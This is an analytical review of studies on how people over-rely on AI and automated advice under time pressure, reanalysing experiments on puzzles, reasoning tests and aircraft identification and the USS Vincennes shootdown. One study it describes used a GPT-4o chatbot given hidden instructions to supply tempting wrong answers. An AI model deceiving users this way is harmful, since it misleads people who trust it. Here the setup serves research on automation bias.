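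In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. When the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best, people who saw it alongside the puzzle gave the same answer 51% of the time without the clock and 56% with it. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). People also kept up their pace after the clock was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave 316 people a single 20-minute session each, with or without the clock.

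| Second experiment | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Over-reliance, no clock (%) | Over-reliance, clock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | — | — |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41 | 59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36 | 44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50 | 44 |

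This time, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice with the puzzle (*p* = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence that time pressure makes people follow flawed advice more often, even when they have everything they need to check it. However, half of the flawed recommendations were for second-best medicines, which still treated the alien. A hurried person could confirm that such a medicine worked and move on without looking for a better one. Hurried people also made more mistakes without advice, and some of their answers would have matched the AI's flawed ones by coincidence. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often that happened in the group without advice.

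Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 among people without advice and by only 0.03 among those who saw it with the puzzle. The difference between these losses is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07 based on the published standard errors, which suggests but doesn't establish that the advice protected people from the effects of time pressure. Hurried people also got through more puzzles. At the average speeds, a hurried person who saw the advice with the puzzle would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while an unhurried one would treat 16 and score 12. If patients were waiting, treating more of them might justify the extra over-reliance.

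As in luggage screening, the timing of the advice mattered. Hurried people who answered first over-relied on the AI less than those who saw its advice immediately, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not score reliably higher. The effect of time pressure may also depend on which part of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) in which people always answered before seeing the advice. Allowing less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and allowing less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because keeping an existing answer is faster.

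### A chatbot with hidden wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult an AI. They ran three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people in total. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

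The chatbot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In Study 1, which had no time limit, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on only about half the questions. They were also more confident than people without it. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

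Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, of whom 228 had a 30-second countdown for each question and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen question, which they answered unaided for comparison.

| Study 2 (%) | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Followed its right answers after opening it | 80.3 | 67.4 |
| Followed its wrong answers after opening it | 74.6 | 72.3 |
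| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9 | 32.6 |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9 | 38.9 |

In these figures, people with the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often, followed its right answers less often and followed its wrong ones at about the same rate. Part of the drop for right answers may come from people who read the answer but ran out of time to enter it, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as an incorrect response. They found no reliable evidence that the limit's effect on following advice differed between right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.10).

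The 30-second limit lowered scores by about 14 percentage points without the chatbot and 13 with it. Accurate AI raised hurried people's scores but did not clearly reduce the amount they lost by hurrying, although Shaw and Nave write in their abstract that it "buffered time-pressure costs". With an accurate chatbot, people who opened it at least twice got 71.3% of questions right within 30 seconds, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. But in Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of their experiments, the limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both for people with no chatbot and for people with an accurate one.

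The abstract's other claim, that faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without a time limit, is better supported. When the chatbot was wrong, the people who opened it at least twice got 20.4% right without a limit and 12.1% with one.

The rate at which people followed the chatbot's wrong answers overstates its influence, because those answers were mistakes people tend to make on their own, and some would have made them anyway. In Study 2, people also scored five or six points higher with the chatbot available than without it, even though it was wrong about half the time.

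### Where the "tripled odds" come from

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in the *Stanford Daily*, applies these results to war. Gupta writes that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people giving in to the chatbot when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave report an odds ratio of 3.19, but it comes from their combined analysis and depends on an unusual comparison.

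They took the questions on which someone had opened the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted the responses into three kinds. The changes they report imply roughly these shares:

| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot (%) | Without the limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76 | 80 |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18 | 6 |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | 6 | 14 |

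The odds ratio compares people who followed the chatbot with those who rejected its answer and got the question right, leaving out those who rejected it and were still wrong. On this measure, the odds of following the chatbot roughly tripled, from about 4 to 1 without the time limit (76 to 18) to 13 to 1 with it (80 to 6). But the share of people who followed it rose by only about four points. If the comparison included everyone who rejected the chatbot's answer, the odds of following it would rise by only about a quarter.

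Gupta's sentence is therefore close to the paper's result, but readers could easily take it to mean that hurried people followed faulty AI three times as often. The time limit mainly affected people who rejected the chatbot's answer, who then had less time to find the right one. This effect would matter less if the AI wrongly recommended an attack, because rejecting the advice might be enough to prevent the harm.

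The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The 80% in the table doesn't match the 72.3% reported for Study 2, although both figures should describe the same people because only Study 2 had a time limit. The combined analysis may have excluded questions on which time ran out. Excluding about a tenth of the questions would account for the gap, but Shaw and Nave do not explain it.

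### Differences between people

An average can hide large differences in how people use advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' pilot studies, many participants said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. In the main experiments, the researchers divided participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and "not-overreliers", and found that behaviour in the first half of the session predicted a person's group in the second. Judging by their test statistics, about two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance.

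People may be more consistent than that, because the researchers classified them using only a handful of flawed recommendations in each half of the session. But the researchers do not say whether they divided people separately for each way of presenting the advice. If they didn't, some of the apparent consistency could come from how the advice was presented.

The less reliant group scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. The more reliant group did not reliably beat the AI. This is partly true by definition, since the more reliant people are those who gave more flawed answers. But the pattern largely held when the researchers classified people using the first half of the session and scored them on the second half.

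An average doesn't show how much operators differ in their reliance on an aid. Suppose that operators follow 59% of wrong recommendations on average. If every operator has the same 59% chance each time, 93% of them will reject at least one of five wrong recommendations. If 59% of operators always follow the aid and the rest never do, only 41% will reject any, and giving the same person a second chance to catch an error achieves nothing. The average could also stay the same under time pressure while some people rely on the aid more and others less. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment can't show who changed, because each person worked either with time pressure or without it.

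Questionnaires have had mixed success in identifying people who over-rely on AI. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between over-reliance and personality. The correlations they report do not match their *p*-values (a correlation of −0.28 among 138 people would give a *p* of about 0.001, not 0.07), so they may be mislabelled regression coefficients.

In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, had lower odds of doing so. The time limit did not noticeably change these links in Study 2. But participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, so following its answers may also have increased their trust.

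Haduong and Smith had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Trust in the particular AI adviser predicted how people used its advice, but general trust in AI and attitudes to risk did not. One risk questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving and another classed 70% as risk-averse, so probably neither measured anything stable. An organization that wanted to find out who relies too much on AI would probably do better to test people with some wrong advice.

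Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the advice to the person. In an exploratory analysis, people who over-relied on AI scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came immediately and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. People who relied on AI less did about as well either way and were quicker with immediate advice.

### Stakes measured in cents

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 shows the largest improvement from a reward, but it combined the reward with feedback. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people with neither the reward nor the feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its answers. The money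 may have made them think harder, but the feedback alone could have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment can't separate the two effects, and people in a crisis often won't learn whether one decision was right before they have to make the next.

Haduong and Smith's participants had no such feedback after two practice reviews. The 80-cent penalty for wrong answers made them use advice less well when a chatbot explained it. When the explanation was highlighted words in the review, the penalty made them accept more of the AI's correct advice without becoming worse at resisting its errors. This only offset the harm done by the highlighting itself, because they still accepted no more correct advice than people who had seen no explanation.

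People had to meet the 30-second limit to earn their 50-cent bonus. With either kind of explanation, the limit made them less likely to accept correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. They averaged 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without the limit, so they rushed more than they had to. One participant admitted to going along with the AI on the timed reviews, but that can't have been the general response, since people who simply deferred would have accepted more correct advice. All these effects are tentative, because in the researchers' statistical models the type of pressure predicted overall accuracy but not how often people accepted correct advice or resisted wrong advice.

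The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. This is probably because people can hardly tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so extra effort does little good. In Study 3, where careful thought can solve the puzzles, unaided accuracy was 64% with the reward and feedback and 42% without them. Higher stakes may therefore improve decisions only when people can find the answer by trying harder.

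The sums were also very small. Someone who was right 55% of the time would lose about 9 cents per review under the penalty, or roughly 70 cents over the eight reviews, and the researchers guaranteed everyone $20 an hour regardless. Swaroop and colleagues offered $3 to the best performer in each condition. Experiments with such small sums can show that people slow down or hurry in response to incentives, but they provide very little evidence of whether someone who feared causing deaths would check the advice more carefully or let the AI decide.

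### Imaginary drone strikes

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used a task with graver, though imaginary, consequences in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators and decide whether to attack. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and some clearly ruled it out. In the morally difficult ones, an attack would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without an AI's recommendation.

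Salatino and colleagues expected hurried officers to rely more on the AI. They cite Tatasciore and Loft's study of uncrewed vehicles, which compared 25 seconds with 12, and they say that hurried people in that study detected fewer of the aid's errors. The study's abstract is less specific and mentions only less accurate use of the advice. If their account is right, time pressure increased over-reliance and not just the rejection of good advice.

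Salatino and colleagues' results do not test this expectation. Officers attacked in 96% of the clear attack scenarios, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of those that ruled out an attack. Scenario type is the only effect on attacks that they report. If the AI recommended attacking in some difficult scenarios and holding back in others, officers could have followed it every time without changing the average attack rate. They do not report how often officers attacked after each recommendation, which is needed to measure reliance.

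Salatino and colleagues did find that officers felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI or had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, average ratings fell from 75 to 69 with the AI, and from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit. The researchers argue that the effect of time pressure supports the idea that it may lead to over-reliance, but a person may feel less responsible for a four-second decision simply because she had little chance to think about it. Participants also gave their ratings after seeing an image of how the decision had turned out, which could have influenced their answers. The drop might still matter in practice, since the airline pilots who felt more responsible also double-checked their automation more often.

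## Military experiments: strike planning and aircraft identification

The Belgian officers worked on a military task, but the published results do not show how often they followed the AI's recommendations. Other researchers have recorded how people use an aid when they match missiles to missions or tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Nearly all of their participants were students, cadets or members of the public.

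### Planning a missile strike

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. Participants acted as planners assigning Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. There were more missions than missiles, and each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. Within those rules, the planners had to cover high-priority missions first and favour missiles that were likely to hit and whose ships were due back in port soon.

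Planners could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the rules on equipment and warheads but was usually not the best available, as the experimenters told the planners during training.

The analysis covers 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who each worked through two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes to make a plan, which earlier trials had shown to be comfortable. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, and the planners had 90 seconds to adapt.

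As hypothesized, the odds of using the aid more often were about twice as high in the rushed scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). With doubled odds, someone with an even chance of using the aid in the relaxed scenario would have a two-in-three chance in the rushed one. People used the aid about equally in both scenarios for the first three and a half minutes, so the difference arose after the new orders arrived.

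However, the new orders cut the time available and also made the existing plan out of date, so people had to plan twice. Someone who asked the computer for help once per plan would have asked once in the relaxed scenario and twice in the rushed one, even if hurrying had no effect on her. A third scenario, with the same new orders and five more minutes to carry them out, would have shown how much of the increase came from time pressure.

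Using the aid did not always mean accepting its plan. The participant with the best score in the rushed scenario used the aid after the orders changed, then improved its plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. Because the computer never broke the rules on equipment and warheads, the experiment cannot show whether hurried planners would have accepted a plan that did.

Overall scores were not reliably lower in the rushed scenario. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild to lower them, or that the extra help from the computer may have made up for it. A group without the aid would have helped separate these explanations. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a real drop in performance.

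Interviews afterwards suggest that people under pressure don't always turn to the machine. Several participants said they should have used the aid once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others had refused to use it because they disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that these people were worst affected by the change of orders. By contrast, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer accepted the aid's plan as good enough.

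Pressure may therefore make people less likely to use an aid that they have to remember to call on. They don't have to remember an alert that appears by itself. Practice could also change this. People did better in their second scenario, which suggests that they were still learning the task, and a trained Navy planner might use the aid out of habit.

### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds.

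After each answer in the timed rounds, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answers. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, and whether its advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still in training. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice.

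Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They were slightly more likely to do so in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 points when it came from a human. This increase may not be an effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds, the experimenters cut the time limit from ten seconds to seven, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always ran these rounds last. The shorter limit, the more obscured aircraft, and fatigue or boredom could each have made people more willing to take advice.

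The effect of time therefore can't be isolated. That would have required showing equally visible aircraft for seven and for ten seconds, in random order. The extra switching was also partly sensible, since nobody could identify an aircraft with certainty when one of its identifying features was completely hidden. The increase was about as large for human advisers as for AI, so it doesn't support the idea that people under pressure defer to machines in particular.

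Horowitz and Kahn offered no hypotheses about time limits or task difficulty because, they write, earlier research had firmly established how both affect reliance. The experiments on luggage, faces and pathology do not support that claim.

On average, people switched more for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser had extensive training, and more for an AI when the adviser was still in training. These averages are more informative than a regression covering all the timed rounds, in which AI advice appeared to raise the chance of switching by 4.5 percentage points. The 90,160 decisions in that regression include about 10,000 in which people had no advice and so could not switch. If the analysis counted these as decisions not to switch, they would lower the average of the group that AI advice was compared with. A gap of about 4.5 points would then appear even if people followed AI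 and human advice equally often.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance varies with a person's background in AI. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would judge it more accurately. To test this, they combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and scores on two quiz questions into an index from 0 to 1.

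According to their model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top. With *p* as the chance of switching and *x* as the person's score on the index, the model has the form

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

where *a* stands for everything else in the model. Setting *a* so that *p* is 20% when *x* is 0 gives a peak of 25% at a score of about 0.42, which matches the published figure. The published 16% matches a score of 1. But the highest score in the survey's summary statistics was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%. The fall to 16% thus seems to describe people more knowledgeable than anyone in the survey.

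Few participants scored near the top. The average score was 0.23, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey is reasonable evidence that people with a little background in AI switched more than people with none, but much weaker evidence about experts.

The curve also measures reliance in general rather than over-reliance, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring over-reliance by looking at how often people switched in the right direction. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least background in AI did so about half the time, while those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time. If that pattern is reliable, those who knew more about AI were better at telling when to take advice.

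Most participants could barely do the task. With no time limit, they got 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who are almost guessing lose little by switching to someone else's answer, and it is hard to argue that they could have recognized wrong advice.

### West Point cadets

Military training could make people either more or less likely to defer to an aid. To examine this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study was prompted by the spread of military decision aids, including those that American forces have used to speed up targeting in the war against Iran.

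In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0%.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice. The public should therefore have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice and the cadets about 524. The published totals are 1,592 and 516, so they appear to cover all of these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong.

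The table shows what happens if half the advice was wrong, as random assignment would roughly produce.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds (published) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| "Rejected" right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds (published) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
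| As a share of rounds with right advice | 90.2% | 88.8% |

The corrected figures for wrong advice agree well with a regression in the same paper that uses only the rounds with wrong advice. It predicts that the public would follow such advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The public's rate is still a little over twice the cadets', but both rates are about double the headline figures.

The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' estimated odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.81. The cadets probably resisted wrong advice better, but they made only 20 such errors, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

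### What the study counted as algorithm aversion

The same correction makes the figures for algorithm aversion implausible. They would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten in rounds where they could see the aircraft well enough to identify it.

This is probably because most of them had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. They also define following advice as switching to it. By that definition, a cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps her own has failed to follow correct advice, and they seem to count her as averse to algorithms.

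A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If people's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 rounds with correct advice. In the other 59, the advice could have corrected a mistake, and cadets would have rejected it in about 30, or half. The public would have rejected it in about 304 of 382 such rounds, or 80%.

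So cadets could be much more willing to accept a correction even though the two figures, 44% and 45%, are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues treat the similar rates as evidence against their prediction that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but the prediction may have been right.

The estimates that cadets rejected 50% of corrections and the public 80% are not reliable. Cadets were probably less accurate with a time limit and partly hidden aircraft than they had been in practice. If 65% of their first answers were right, they would have rejected 68% of corrections instead of half. The rates also depend on how much of the advice was right. If 53% of it was, the rejection rates would be about 30% for cadets and 70% for the public. But under any of these assumptions, the cadets are less averse than the public.

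Applying the calculation to wrong advice widens the gap between cadets and the public, because cadets had more right answers that could be overturned. Based on the practice scores and an even split, wrong advice would have overturned about 10% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more likely to dismiss right advice than to accept wrong advice. They base this on 718 cases against 143 for the public, and 229 against 20 for the cadets. The conclusion does not follow, because the larger counts probably include many cases in which people agreed with the AI. Separating the trials in which the advice conflicted with the first answer would show whether the conclusion is true, and the researchers should have the data to do it.

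The reported switching rates are also inconsistent. The summary statistics give 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%, with no explanation for the difference. Cadets switched less in both sets of figures.

### Why the cadets might have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their regression, however, people's background in AI did not reliably predict whether they followed wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it, does not seem to explain their advantage.

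Their skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation, since someone who can identify the aircraft has less reason to change her answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete. Effort could also matter. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and the course director offered them a few bonus points. Many members of the public may have put little effort into an online survey, which would explain why young people with a university education scored only 52% in practice.

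The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets attend a selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters, because identifying an aircraft from its shape takes no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about participants' first answers, but the study is about how people use advice from an AI, and three years of using chatbots could have changed that. They themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to greater exposure since 2022. Testing civilian students and cadets in the same month would remove this problem, and testing cadets before and after their AI courses would give better evidence about training.

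The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

In this experiment, however, the advice was right about half the time regardless of the description. On a question with two answers, that is no better than guessing, so people who ignored the advice lost nothing. An aid that was right 90% of the time would be a fairer test of calibration, because cadets who were merely stubborn would then do worse.

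### What the cadets' results leave out

The paper's hypothesis was only that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, partly because battle requires speed. Defense One (2026) instead describes a hypothesis that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice. The experiment did not vary the pressure on cadets, and its figures for wrong advice come entirely from the easier rounds, so they don't compare easier rounds with harder ones either.

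The study also covers only commission errors. When there was no advice, participants gave just one answer, so the researchers could not see whether people overlook a threat that an aid fails to flag. Such omission errors could be the more important failure for an operator watching a radar screen for hours. In the cockpit experiments, training reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors, so the cadets' success in rejecting wrong advice may not mean they would notice threats an aid misses.

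The cadets also differed from commanders. They were about 23 on average, were not yet officers and had nothing at stake in the test beyond the bonus points. A colonel's greater experience could make her better at spotting bad advice or more used to accepting advice from her staff and systems. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

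Researchers can recruit senior commanders for such experiments. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) studied how time pressure and complete or incomplete information affected 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force. In 74 sessions on a training simulator, the commanders sent aircraft to intercept an attack. The study did not test whether commanders follow a machine's recommendation, but researchers could test this by adding an aid that is sometimes wrong to the same kind of simulator.

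### What officers say they trust

Surveys have reached more senior officers than the experiments on advice, but they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* explains that he described hypothetical AI systems to the officers and varied nine features of how forces used the systems, with what results and under whose oversight. This design lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

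Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the results for strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in an escalating crisis. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. *Trust but verify* (2024), his commentary for the Brookings Institution, reports that officers generally questioned the merits of working alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a near-equal power.

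Lushenko argues that his findings contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The findings show that officers have discriminating opinions about AI when they have time to fill in a survey, but not whether those officers would follow a wrong recommendation in a crisis. Their opinions may not predict what they would do, since the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message also said that such a message was not enough to act on.

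The West Point study gives another reason not to infer behaviour from attitudes. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less often. In the regression, attitudes to AI did not reliably predict who followed the advice. General trust in AI did not reliably predict behaviour in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment either.

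Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. An officer might do this because she expects an enemy to use similar weapons or because her superiors want them, and neither reason requires her to think the weapons are accurate. To find out how well stated trust predicts reliance, researchers could give officers the survey and then a timed task with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

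## Two air-defence failures: USS Vincennes and Patriot

The West Point cadets identified aircraft in pictures, with no lives at stake. American air-defence crews have had to make the same kind of judgment about real aircraft in minutes or less. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In their 2024 brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues present these as opposite failures, in which the Patriot crews trusted their system too much and the Vincennes crew did not act on the information from theirs. The official inquiries support this account of the Patriot crews better than that of the Vincennes crew.

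### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, for Dubai at 06:47 UTC on 3 July 1988. Four minutes earlier, Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what Aegis had recorded.

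| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Events aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | — | The radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military signal and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
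| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53–06:54 | 14 to 12 | 12,000 to 12,370 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The airliner carried about 290 people. Captain William Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the command centre.

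The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The approaching aircraft did not answer any of the ship's radio warnings.

### The signal and the altitude

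Rogers received two pieces of wrong information, one about the aircraft's signal and the other about its altitude, and they had different origins.

A warship can use identification friend or foe (IFF) to query an unknown aircraft electronically, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is only for military aircraft. Throughout the flight, Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner, with the code the control tower had assigned.

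The Mode II code came from a separate IFF display. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the display did not follow aircraft automatically. He had to change its distance setting by hand, and for almost 90 seconds it was still set to receive signals from near the airport. The Department of Defense report concludes that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The signal was probably real, and the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft.

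No instrument seems to have shown the airliner descending. A petty officer who relayed information about air threats began reporting a falling altitude when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, although his console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude by glancing at his console, but he passed the reports on and later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who made them. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude.

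Other crew members read the altitude correctly. The warnings they broadcast to the aircraft gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The team arrived after the formal hearings had closed, so this is an interpretation made after the event. The report also says that he may have read out distances, which were falling, and that he or his listeners mistook them for altitudes.

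In *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, Cox (2018) instead blames a reused track number. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and then as 4131, and the system reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and received accurate information about the Navy jet rather than the airliner.

The inquiry's timeline partly supports him. An operator on Vincennes briefly called up 4474 and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, the crew reported that their target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner's speed was about 385. However, 4474 was apparently no longer in the system by the time of the first descent report that the inquiry accepted, and the distances in the petty officer's reports fit the airliner. None of the three explanations accounts for all the evidence.

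### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, according to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues add that the crew rejected this output, and they cite the shootdown as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

The inquiry supports neither statement. An operator on Vincennes first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", and another crew member tagged it as an F-14 after the Mode II report. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and people had to make that judgment.

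Aegis recorded accurate data that fitted an airliner, including the steady climb and the Mode III code. An early Los Angeles Times report, *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*, described leaks that Aegis had "properly identified the speed and altitude" of the airliner. That report was closer to the inquiry's findings than later accounts are.

These data were inconclusive, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed airline routes and used civilian codes. The Department of Defense report also contains conflicting views on how much the errors mattered. Its investigators thought that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an F-14 could still have attacked from 13,000 feet and the aircraft kept approaching without replying.

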